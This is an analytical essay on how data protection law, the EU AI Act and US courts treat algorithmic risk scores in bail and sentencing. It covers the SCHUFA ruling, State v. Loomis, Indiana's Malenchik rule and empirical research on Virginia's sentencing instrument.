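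The CJEU found that the automated decision took place at SCHUFA, where no human was involved. It used the banks' behavior only to show that the score had serious effects, and it never had to decide how much thought a loan officer must put in. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a commentary for lawyers, is right about the outcome but imprecise about the reasoning. It reads the case as a finding that human involvement at the banks made no difference because staff followed the scores almost every time.

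### If a judge nearly always follows the score

Suppose a judge detains 95 of every 100 defendants whom an instrument labels high risk. By the logic of SCHUFA, calculating the score would itself be a decision to detain, made by whoever ran the instrument, even though the judge signed the order. This would still be true if the judge thought hard about low-risk defendants, because the finding about German banks also concerned only bad scores.

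But the figure of 95 does not show whether a judge draws strongly on the score. One judge might have detained 60 of those 100 people on the file alone and 95 with the score. Another might have detained 94 without the score, because it reflects the same charges and convictions that judges have always considered. Their records would look identical, but only the first judge draws strongly on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bad score *leads* to refusal, which is a claim about cause. To establish that scores have a similar effect on a judge's decisions, someone would have to compare decisions made with and without them.

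There are also legal reasons why the ruling does not carry over directly. The GDPR excludes the work of police, prosecutors and criminal courts, which comes under a separate directive, and neither law binds American courts. Article 5(3) of the European Convention on Human Rights also entitles anyone arrested on suspicion of a crime to be brought promptly before a judge or similar officer, so no exception in data protection law could remove the judge from a European bail hearing.

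The analogy is weaker still for an instrument such as Virginia's bail form. SCHUFA's software worked without human help, whereas a Virginia officer fills in the form and may override its recommendation. Entering facts into a computer doesn't normally stop the calculation from being automated, but the power to override the result might. A court would have to decide whether the officer's part was meaningful before it considered the judge's.

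How well the argument about gaps applies depends on the instrument. The Public Safety Assessment's rules are public, so a defense lawyer can explain a client's score and challenge it. COMPAS's weights are secret, which makes it much closer to SCHUFA. Its owner takes no part in the hearing, and the judge, like the bank, cannot explain the score because nobody has explained it to her. The CJEU's main policy reason therefore applies almost fully to secret instruments, although a bail hearing, unlike a loan application, has a lawyer, a public record and an appeal.

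Treating the score as a decision would also give the defendant the standard safeguard, a right to human intervention, but the human already in place is the judge who keeps following the score. The right would be more useful if the defendant could use it before the hearing to have the agency that produced the score correct a wrong entry, while the correction could still affect the outcome.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

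The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), fully in force since February 5, 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

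The Act also changes what happens when a decision fails the test. Fully automated decisions with significant effects used to be prohibited, with narrow exceptions. They are now generally lawful, provided that the organization informs people, lets them make representations, and enables them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A ban with exceptions remains mainly for sensitive information such as health data. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive scheme built on safeguards. While the bill was before Parliament, the charity Public Law Project warned in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that, outside the sensitive categories, people would lose their right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

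Both descriptions are accurate. The new definition of human involvement is clearer than the old one and, as worded, at least as strict, but whether a decision meets it now matters less.

Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) now set out parallel rules for criminal justice. They define meaningful involvement in the same way, and the definition fits a judge using a risk score fairly well because a risk score is a profile. The more the judge's order depends on the score, the harder it is to call the judge's involvement meaningful. A judge who agrees with the recommendation after hearing argument and reading the file should meet the definition, while one who signs whatever the form recommends should not. The Act gives no threshold, however, and ministers may declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

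Whether the law restricts full automation also depends on what the form asks. The criminal justice rules restrict it only where it uses sensitive data, which includes health data but not criminal records. The Public Safety Assessment uses no sensitive data, so these sections would not forbid a machine to act on its scores alone, as long as the safeguards were in place. Virginia's bail form counts drug treatment history, which is probably health data. If so, full automation would need explicit consent or legal authority.

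Police and other criminal justice bodies can also skip the safeguards, including telling the person about the decision, if this is necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The human review then happens after the decision is made, when the person affected may not know there is anything to object to.

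Parliament chose a much looser test for the intelligence services. The rules on entirely automated processing do not apply to a decision if a human being has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if the officer never uses that opportunity. In the terms used earlier, the test requires timing and power but no examination. It also shows that the drafters were able to write a weaker rule when they wanted to.

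### Other tests, and how the judge fares

The EU's counterpart for police and criminal justice data is Article 11 of Directive 2016/680. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorizes the decision and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The directive makes no exception for consent or contract, which is sensible because a person in custody is poorly placed to refuse consent. Like the GDPR, it does not define "solely".

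The most specific test comes from California, where the state's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for automated decision-making technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply. The rules cover matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care, and bind businesses, not courts.

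California's standard is still useful for assessing a judge. A judge who takes a COMPAS score of 8 to mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending would fail at the first step, however long she spent on the case, because the score is a rank within a comparison group. Few other legal tests would detect this mistake, because they concern attention and authority, and she lacks neither.

Virginia's 2025 statute on AI-based tools in criminal justice keeps decisions on matters such as pretrial release, sentencing and parole with a human decision-maker. People can still raise any objection the law otherwise permits to the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction. The statute doesn't set a standard for how closely the decision-maker must look at the case. It also isn't obvious that a worksheet with a handful of point values counts as an AI-based tool.

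| Rule | Human involvement that suffices | A judge who signs every recommendation unread | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority, competence and attention to all relevant data, according to regulators | Would fail, but criminal cases fall outside the GDPR | In force; amendments pending |
| EU Directive 2016/680, Article 11 | Undefined | Would probably fail if courts follow the GDPR guidance | In force through national laws |
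| UK criminal justice rules | "Meaningful", judged partly by the role of profiling | Would very probably fail | In force |
| UK intelligence services rules | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence | Would pass | In force |
| California's rules | Understanding, review and authority | Would fail, but courts are not covered | Compliance date January 1, 2027 |
| Virginia's 2025 statute | A human decision-maker | Would probably pass | In force |

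The third column describes what the tests mean in principle. They are hard to enforce against a judge, because an outsider seldom knows what the judge read and courts are reluctant to question a colleague about it.

### The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

The EU's AI Act also uses the word "solely", but to describe the evidence behind a prediction, whereas the GDPR uses it to describe the absence of a human from the decision. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on assessing personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. A judge's careful review of the output would therefore not make a banned system legal.

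The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The Act's preamble gives examples of the personal characteristics the ban is concerned with, such as nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car. Singling out a man for where he lives and what he owes, with no suspicion against him, would clearly violate the ban.

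It is harder to tell whether the ban covers bail scores. The defendant is already under suspicion on the basis of evidence, and instruments such as the Public Safety Assessment rely heavily on recorded charges and convictions. But the exemption refers to involvement in a crime, and a bail score predicts a future one. Most such scores probably fall outside the ban, because the Act separately lists some tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, and there would be little point in regulating them if they were all illegal. High-risk systems must meet further requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. An instrument that relied mostly on questions about attitudes and personality, and little on the person's record, would be much more likely to be banned.

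Many risk instruments may not be AI systems under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, gives the definition as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. Software that adds up nine fixed factors arguably doesn't infer anything, and a clerk who adds them up by hand isn't a machine-based system. A state could therefore avoid the ban by using a cruder instrument. However, the AI Act leaves the GDPR and Directive 2016/680 unaffected, so their rules on automated decisions may still apply to software that the AI Act doesn't cover.

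### Whether Article 22 has changed

As of early December 2026, the EU has not adopted any change to Article 22, though one is well advanced. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions under the Commission's text.

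Member states were uneasy too. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a compromise that restored the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions but loosened one of them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision, which would settle an old argument about whether automation is ever strictly "necessary" in such cases. The compromise would make automated lending easier to justify without changing what "solely" means.

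The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and the package was still before Parliament in mid-November.

This is separate from the amendments to the AI Act, which began in the same reform effort but moved faster. The EU adopted those amendments on June 29, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The European Parliament's announcement of the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), says the amendments keep the law's main provisions.

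### Release with a judge and without one

Kentucky has used both kinds of decision for pretrial release. Under a program that the state's supreme court extended statewide in 2017, pretrial officers released many people charged with nonviolent misdemeanors without waiting for a judge if their risk scores were low enough. An officer still handled the paperwork, but the court's order and the score determined the result, so these releases come close to full automation under the regulators' reading of "solely". Other defendants went before a judge as usual.

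The program automated only decisions that favored the defendant. That matters legally because the UK's criminal justice rules apply only to adverse decisions, and the EU directive is aimed at them. A defendant has no reason to complain about being sent home early, but a neighbor he has threatened may. Neither set of rules gives her a right to object, because the decision isn't about her.

Her case also shows a limit of rules, because threats that are not on the form cannot affect an automatic release. A judge might hear about them from the prosecutor, or learn from the defense that a man who missed two court dates was in hospital both times. But a judge who is free to consider such facts can also be influenced by ones that should not count, such as a defendant's manner in the dock, and may not realize it.

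Judges and automatic rules each have an advantage when it comes to reasons. A judge can explain an order in terms the defendant understands and respond to what his lawyer said, but bail hearings are often short, and the stated reason may not be the actual one. The reason for an automatic decision is thin, just the charge and the score, but it is the true and complete cause of the result. Whether that satisfies anyone depends on whether they can also find out where the score came from.

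Errors also spread differently in assisted and automated decisions. For example, a software update might make a county's system count dismissed charges as convictions, pushing 40 of 1,000 defendants over the cutoff for detention. If detention is automatic above the cutoff, all 40 stay in jail. If judges check the records and catch one mistake in four, they release 10 of the 40. If judges follow the score without checking, the result is the same as automatic detention, even though the county still pays judges to decide.

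However, automation also makes errors easier to correct. Because the faulty rule treats every affected defendant in the same way, an analyst who spots the pattern can correct all future cases by fixing the rule once. When twenty judges each misjudge different people, their errors form no such pattern, and no single fix will correct them.

Timing makes the largest difference to a defendant who wants to object. At a bail hearing, his lawyer can say the form is wrong before the judge signs anything. The safeguards for fully automated decisions mostly apply only after the decision, when he may already have spent several nights in jail, and they help only someone who knows what to challenge. In a separate case against Uber, six drivers had to go to court to obtain their data and an explanation of the systems that affected their work. They largely won in 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal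 ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems.

A judge's presence does not remove that last obstacle if the formula is secret, as Eric Loomis found at his sentencing.

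## The score as one factor among several: State v. Loomis

Loomis came before Judge Scott Horne in La Crosse, Wisconsin, on August 12, 2013. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in the city six months earlier. He said he had driven it only afterwards. Under a plea agreement he admitted two of the five charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, which concerned the shooting and the gun, but had them "read in". This Wisconsin practice lets the judge consider dropped charges when choosing a sentence, up to the maximum for the admitted ones, here seventeen and a half years.

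An agent of the state's corrections department wrote a presentence report on Loomis and attached his COMPAS results, which were high on all three bars. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the report also warned that the department intended the scores to help choose people for treatment and set the conditions of supervision, not to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still cited all three bars as factors in choosing the sentence.

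Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne refused probation because the crime was serious and the risk of reoffending was, in his view, extremely high. He based that view on Loomis's record, his earlier conduct under supervision and "the risk assessment tools". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Going by Horne's remarks, the score was one of three pieces of evidence for the risk, which was one of his two reasons for refusing probation.

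Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and Horne refused. An appeals court referred the case to the state's supreme court, which upheld the sentence in July 2016 without a dissent.

### Three objections

All of Loomis's objections to the score rested on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

Loomis argued that the secrecy of COMPAS's weights violated his right to be sentenced based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), justices of the US Supreme Court had found that a judge denied a defendant due process by imposing a death sentence based partly on a confidential report the defendant had no chance to answer. The Wisconsin court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had read the same pages as Judge Horne, and could check the answers on the form and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

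That addresses hidden pages but not hidden weights, so a defendant still cannot show that his score of 8 should have been a 6. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), contrasted his case with hearings on the commitment of sex offenders, where the state's experts testify about the instruments they used and the defense can cross-examine them. The only expert who testified about COMPAS in Loomis's case was his own, the psychologist David Thompson, who said that judges should not use it to decide on incarceration.

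The justices had little firm evidence about the accuracy of COMPAS. New York had found the recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its inmates, while a 2010 study for the same department found it reliable, though the violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. The court said in a footnote that it was in no position to judge this research.

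Loomis also argued that using a score based on other people's behavior violated his right to an individualized sentence. Thompson argued by analogy that if 95 percent of defendants who go to trial are found guilty, nobody would conclude that the next defendant can skip the trial. The court agreed that a sentence would raise due process problems if the score were the determinative factor, but it found that a score used alongside other factors gave the judge more complete information about the individual. The corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the software does not register.

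The objection also applies to predictions judges make without a score. A judge who expects a man with twelve arrests to offend again is reasoning from other people with long records. The judge can, however, consider facts that are not on the form, and the court's answer depends on the judge's willingness to look for them.

Finally, Loomis objected to any use of gender, because an earlier Wisconsin ruling forbade judges to sentence on that basis. COMPAS's method was secret, so the two sides disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis thought that being male counted as a risk factor. The State said that the software assessed everyone in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. The court held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, because men reoffend more on average, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had not brought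 an equal protection claim, so the justices did not have to address a US Supreme Court decision that had refused to let accurate generalizations about young men and drunk driving justify a beer law.

The accuracy argument fits Loomis's account of the software better than the State's. If men's raw totals run higher and the software ranks men only against other men, a man will get a lower decile than a woman with the same total. Equal deciles would then hide the difference in risk that the court wanted judges to know about.

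### Uses, limits and warnings

Having rejected the objections, the Wisconsin Supreme Court set rules for future cases. A judge may treat a COMPAS score as relevant to diverting low-risk offenders from prison, to assessing whether someone "can be supervised safely and effectively in the community", and to setting the terms of probation or supervision and the response to violations. There are three limits. A judge may not use the score:

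1. to determine whether an offender is incarcerated;
2. to determine the severity of the sentence;
3. as the determinative factor when judging whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective.

The judge must also explain the other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed".

In addition, any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry written cautions. Four of them concern accuracy:

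- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the software weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- Users must keep monitoring such instruments and adjusting them to changing populations.

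The final list in the opinion merges two of these and adds that scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals, and that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing. The court expected the list to change, and said that the caution about Wisconsin should be removed or rewritten once someone had done the study.

A judge who reads these cautions learns that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. The caution about minority offenders is the hardest to act on. A judge who treated a Black defendant's 8 as a 7 would openly bring race into the sentence, while one who ignored the caution would leave in place whatever bias the studies found.

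Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who decided whether to grant bail in fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Simplifying the language or adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made no difference. Participants became clearly less likely to follow the advice only when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. The change was harmful, because they mostly stopped following the advice in cases where it was closer to the truth. The participants were laypeople deciding about bail, and a judge who sees the warnings every week might treat them differently. Still, the experiment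 gives little reason to expect written warnings to change judges' decisions much.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, would have gone further and required any judge who considers a score to evaluate its relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At oral argument the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the subject, but the court turned it down over her objection without giving a reason. If seven justices with months to prepare could not get the information, it is hard to see how a trial judge with a full calendar could write the evaluation she wanted. But her requirement would at least make judges notice when they could not say what a score was good for.

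### Indiana's earlier rule

Much of the Wisconsin approach follows the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His presentence report included a score of 41, in the high-risk category, on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). The LSI-R is a questionnaire on topics such as criminal history, work, family, friends and attitudes. A second instrument showed a high probability of substance dependence. The judge mentioned both results twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

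The Indiana justices held unanimously that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, so it cannot be a reason for a harsher or milder penalty. A judge also may not use it to set the total length of a sentence. A judge may consider it when deciding how the offender serves the sentence, including whether to suspend all or part of it, the terms of probation, and the choice of treatment program. The LSI-R's manual supported the restriction, since its developers wrote that they had never designed the instrument to help establish a just penalty.

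On the same day, the court applied its reasoning to a defendant with a relatively low LSI-R score. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010), the man, who had been convicted of child molesting, complained that the trial judge had not treated the score as mitigating. Under the rule in Malenchik, scores are neither mitigating nor aggravating factors, though a defendant may still cite a low one when asking for a suspended sentence.

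The two courts differ mainly in their attitude to the instruments. The Indiana justices thought the research impressive, told trial judges that they should consider the scores if possible, and required no warnings. They also disapproved of an earlier state appeals decision that had criticized scoring models for undercutting individualized sentences. Later Indiana opinions listed under vLex's *J.S. v. State* (2010), including *Morrell v. State* and *Mehringer v. State*, quote the justices' rule, and Mehringer's score came from the Indiana Risk Assessment System rather than the LSI-R.

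Wisconsin's rule depends heavily on whether a score was "determinative", a word the court never defined. Indiana judges do not have to ask this, because their rule depends on what question the judge uses the score to answer.

### Three meanings of "determinative"

A determinative factor could be the only reason for a decision, a reason without which the decision would have been different, or the reason given the most weight among several. To see how these meanings differ, suppose that three judges each have a different defendant with a high risk score and must choose between probation and prison. Each judge gives points to the reasons against probation and chooses prison if the points add up to 10 or more.

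| Judge | Offense | Record | Score | Only reason? | Would the result change without it? | Weightiest reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5 | 4 | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Baker | 6 | 5 | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| Clark | 0 | 0 | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adams reaches 11 points with the score and 9 without it, so her defendant goes to prison because of a factor she gives little weight. Baker gives the score much more weight, but his defendant would still go to prison without it, with 11 points instead of 20. Clark considers only the score.

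If "determinative" means the sole reason, Clark is the only one who could be breaking the rule, and he probably isn't. Every defendant at a sentencing hearing has committed an offense, so Clark can always cite it as another reason.

If "determinative" means that the result would change without the score, Adams breaks the rule too. But she is using the score as the court seems to have intended, as modest extra information in a close case. If the score is never allowed to change a result, there is little point in letting judges see it. This meaning also makes all three of Adams's factors determinative at once, because her decision would change without the record, which would leave 7 points, or without the offense, which would leave 6. The court wrote of "the" determinative factor, which suggests that there can be only one.

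The weightiest-reason meaning fits that wording better. Under it, Baker and Clark violate the rule and Adams does not, even though the score decided whether Adams's defendant went free and did not decide that for Baker's. It is also the hardest meaning to enforce, because real judges do not assign points to their reasons.

Parts of the opinion support each of the three meanings. The justices wrote that the score was not determinative because other independent factors supported Horne's decision, which suggests the first. They accepted his assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which suggests the second. They also found that he had given it "little or no weight", which suggests the third. If these findings were all right, Loomis would lose under any of the three meanings, so the court did not need to choose.

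In her concurrence, Chief Justice Roggensack tried to make the holding more precise by writing that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This distinction helps only if one can say what a judge does with a score when he considers it without relying on it. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Lamont L. Travis* (2013), as quoted in Rosenberg's brief, a judge actually relies on information when he gives it explicit attention, so that it forms part of the basis for the sentence. Horne relied on the risk assessment tools by that standard, because he named them among his reasons for ruling out probation. Rosenberg reports that the appeals court also thought he had relied on them.

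In practice, the rule probably works much as it would under the narrowest reading. A higher court can enforce the duty to state independent reasons, but those reasons need only be good enough to support the sentence. Adams can truthfully cite the offense and the record, and another judge might well have chosen prison on those grounds. Adams would have chosen probation on those grounds alone, but her stated reasons would not reveal that.

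### The same sentence without the score

In January 2015, almost seventeen months after the sentencing, Horne said "the sentence would have been exactly the same" if COMPAS had not been attached to the report. He had first considered Loomis's history and offenses and then the score, which reinforced his view.

If this is true, the score added confidence but changed nothing, and the extra confidence may not have been worth much. COMPAS works largely from criminal history, and Thompson testified that its recidivism and violence bars depended only on criminal history, current age and age at first offense. Horne had already considered the history. When a score based on a man's arrests agrees with a judge who is troubled by those arrests, the agreement is not independent confirmation. In Malenchik, the Indiana justices rejected a similar complaint about duplication because sentencing evidence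 often overlaps. That is a fair reason to admit a score, but it doesn't make the overlap corroboration. A score can still add a tested estimate of how strongly such facts are linked to reoffending, though even this advantage may be small. Abrahamson cites a study of parolees in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did.

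Horne also did not say what he would have done with a low score. He compared only a high score with no score. A judge might count 12 points against probation before he opens the report, where 10 is enough for prison. A high score raises the total to 15 and a missing score leaves it at 12, so he can honestly say that the score made no difference. But if a low score would have reduced the total to 8, the defendant would have received probation, so the score was a factor in the decision even though this one confirmed the judge's view.

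Horne's statement is hard to check because he was describing how he would have reasoned in a situation that never arose. He also had a sentence to defend. He could have been honest and still mistaken, since people who know how a decision turned out are poorly placed to reconstruct what they would have thought if they hadn't seen one of the documents.

Wisconsin courts had been skeptical of such statements before. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Sentencing* (2002) summarizes *State v. Groth*, in which a trial judge later denied having relied on a claim that the defendant beat pregnant women. The appeals court held that the denial did not bind it, reviewed the record itself and found the denial partly inaccurate. According to the opinion published by the Wisconsin Court System, the appeals court sent the case back for resentencing. Rosenberg quoted Travis for the same principle.

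In Loomis, the justices compared Horne's account with the sentencing transcript and found the two consistent, because he had also discussed the crime, Loomis's record and the protection of the public. But a transcript that lists several reasons is equally consistent with the score having been decisive. Horne had sentenced Loomis without seeing the new cautions, and the justices also relied on his assurance to conclude that this did no harm because the sentence would have been the same.

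Loomis was also in a weak position under the ordinary rule for inaccurate information. As the appeals court restated it in *State v. Michael J. Wegge*, a defendant must prove that the information was inaccurate and that the judge actually relied on it. The State has to show that the error was harmless only after the defendant has proved both. A defendant who cannot see how the software weighs his answers will seldom be able to prove that his score is inaccurate.

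A transcript can leave it unclear what a judge said. In Malenchik, missing punctuation in the court reporter's transcript left the Indiana justices unable to tell how the trial judge had used the scores from two instruments. The judge may have said that the risk of reoffending was high "according to" the instruments, which would base the finding of risk on the scores. Or the judge may have meant that, according to the instruments, there were things to be done for the defendant, which would use the scores to plan treatment. The justices went on to approve that second use.

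If judges were willing, they could provide a more reliable check by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the score and then recording any change. This would not show how the score influenced their reading of everything that followed, but it would provide a dated record of the sentence they had in mind beforehand, which would otherwise have to be guessed later.

### Prison and supervision

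The court's first limit bars judges from using a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison, but its list of permitted uses includes assessing whether he can be supervised safely in the community. For a defendant like Loomis, these are nearly the same decision. If Horne concludes that Loomis can't be supervised safely in the community, Loomis goes to prison. Rosenberg's brief quotes Horne as saying that judges had regular training in using COMPAS to decide on "prison incarceration versus community supervision", which he presents as a single choice.

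The meaning of the first limit depends on how "determine" is read. If it means "influence at all", the limit contradicts the permitted use, since a finding that someone is too risky to supervise influences whether he is locked up. If it means "settle alone", there is no contradiction, but the first limit adds little to the third. The court called the third limit a corollary of the department's warnings.

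One way to reconcile the rules is to split the decision into two steps. The judge first decides, without the score, whether the crime is serious enough to require prison regardless of risk. If it is, the score is irrelevant. If the crime allows either prison or community supervision, the judge then decides whether supervision would be safe, and may use the score to help answer that question. This is consistent with the idea that risk should not lengthen a punishment beyond what the offender deserves, but a high score can still help send someone to prison when the offense did not require it.

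Another way would be to let scores count only in the defendant's favor, as Virginia does for nonviolent offenders. Using scores to divert low-risk people from prison, which the court permits, fits this reading. But the court also permits using them to assess whether someone can be supervised safely, and that assessment can go against the defendant. The justices also upheld a sentence in which a high score had been cited against probation, so they cannot have meant that scores may only help the defendant.

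Indiana's rule has a milder form of the same weakness. Judges there cannot use a score to set the length of a sentence, but they can use it to decide whether to suspend the sentence. A suspended year is very different from a year in custody for the person sentenced.

### Reasons on the record

The best reply to these criticisms is that stated reasons give a higher court something to review. Although no rule can reveal how much weight a judge privately gave to a score, a judge who has to name other grounds must at least look for them, and the defendant can contest each one. Abrahamson made this argument for her own, stricter requirement, adding that it would give the public an understandable explanation of the sentence.

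Loomis himself had benefited from a stated reason. At the same sentencing hearing, Horne also dealt with a separate case about the sale of prescription pills and mistakenly said that Loomis's conduct had led to a person's death. Because Horne said this aloud, the defense could point out the error. The State conceded it, and Horne modified the sentence. If Horne had kept the belief to himself, Loomis would have served the extra punishment without knowing why.

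But whether a death resulted from the pills is a question of fact, while no source gives the correct weight for a COMPAS score. Reviewing courts also defer heavily to trial judges on questions of weight. A judge's stated reasons therefore protect defendants much better against false facts than against too much reliance on a score.

The ruling also gives judges a reason not to mention the score. At oral argument, Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never referred to COMPAS. A judge who is swayed by the score but cites only the crime and the record is safer on appeal than one who also cites the score. Abrahamson's requirement would remove that advantage only if it applied whenever a score was in the file, so that judges had to mention the score even if only to say they had ignored it.

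## How far a score moves a judge's decision, and for whom

The records of thousands of cases can show whether risk scores change sentences in general, although a transcript cannot show whether a score changed one particular sentence. Scores could influence judges in three ways. A score gives the judge information about the defendant's risk. It may come with a recommendation that acts as a default, the option that takes the least effort or explanation. It can also reduce the judge's share of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime, because whoever designed the tool will be blamed too. A score can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a judge who already thinks a defendant is harmless learns nothing from a low score, but may be readier to release him with official advice to point to.

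### Either side of Virginia's cutoff

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing after Virginia adopted its risk assessment instrument for nonviolent offenders statewide in July 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheets after conviction. If the score fell below the cutoff, they ticked a box on the cover page labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A judge who wanted to see the score had to turn past the cover page.

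Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cutoff with people who scored just above it. Comparing everyone who had a tick with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because people with low scores have shorter records and would get lighter sentences anyway. People a point either side of the cutoff differ little except for the tick, so the tick probably causes any sudden jump in sentences there. This method, called regression discontinuity, fails if officials adjust the answers to get the result they want, as one of the bail officers Riley interviewed admitted doing. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of this and found none. Scores did not obviously bunch on one side of the cutoff, and the people on either side were similar in age, race, record and offense.

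In the 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac, people just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to their published article puts the gap in sentence length at 1.75 months, when the average sentence was a little under 11 months. The margin of error is wide, from about five days to more than three months.

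Two people a point apart pose almost the same risk, so this gap mostly measures the effect of the recommendation rather than the score's value as information. Virginia's guidelines also let judges give probation to someone below the cutoff without explanation, while giving it to someone above the cutoff was a departure from the guidelines that they had to explain in writing. Some judges may still have treated the "low risk" tick as information, because a judge who never turned to the score would have seen only whether that box was ticked.

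The score predicted little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.58. Stevenson and Doleac built another model using machine learning and many more facts about each person, but it reached only 0.59. They suspect that both figures are low because the instrument covers a fairly uniform group of low-level offenders, whose risks are hard to tell apart. Even so, after the state adopted the instrument, the association between predicted risk and sentence length, measured across the whole range of scores, grew by roughly a quarter.

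Virginia judges diverted only 44 percent of the offenders whom the form recommended for diversion, and 16 percent of those it did not recommend. About 30 percent of the people who seemed eligible had no completed form, partly because officials were less likely to fill one in when the prosecutor and the defense had already agreed on a sentence. Around nine in ten felony convictions in the state come from guilty pleas, and the form is available during plea negotiations. Some of what looks like a judge's response to the score is therefore the prosecutor's response, or reflects both lawyers' guess about what the judge will accept.

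### Why incarceration did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the instrument kept more offenders out of prison, as the legislature had hoped. They compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after July 2002, so that any trend affecting both groups would cancel out. In the published version, eligible offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 1 percentage point and their sentences lengthened by about 4 percent, but neither change is clearly different from zero. In one simulation in the appendix, the incarceration rate would have fallen by 19 percentage points if judges had given a sentence without incarceration to every offender recommended for one.

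The likely explanation is that judges read an unticked box as a warning, although the form was only supposed to recommend leniency for some people. Suppose 200 offenders come before the courts and half of them score below the cutoff. At the rates Stevenson and Doleac found, judges divert 44 people from the low group and 16 from the high group, 60 in all. If judges had previously diverted 30 percent of both groups, that would also have been 60. The 30 percent is invented, because nobody scored offenders before the instrument existed. In this example, the form would have changed which offenders went to prison without changing how many did.

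Stevenson and Doleac found no good evidence that this reshuffle reduced crime, which it could have done by locking up people who were more likely to reoffend. The share of eligible offenders with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by a statistically insignificant 0.8 percentage points. If the three years start at release, the rise is a statistically significant 1.6 points, but a similar measure based on new felony charges shows no clear change. The safest reading is that any benefit to public safety was too small to detect.

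The instrument also lost influence over time. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, shrank a year later, and in most later periods was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45 to 50 percent of low-risk offenders in the early years, including an earlier pilot, and 35 to 40 percent by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training and novelty drew attention to the form at first, or that judges tried it and did not find it useful. Local services probably matter too, since a judge cannot send someone to a treatment program the county does not have. The working paper cites research suggesting that judges divert more low-risk offenders where such alternatives exist.

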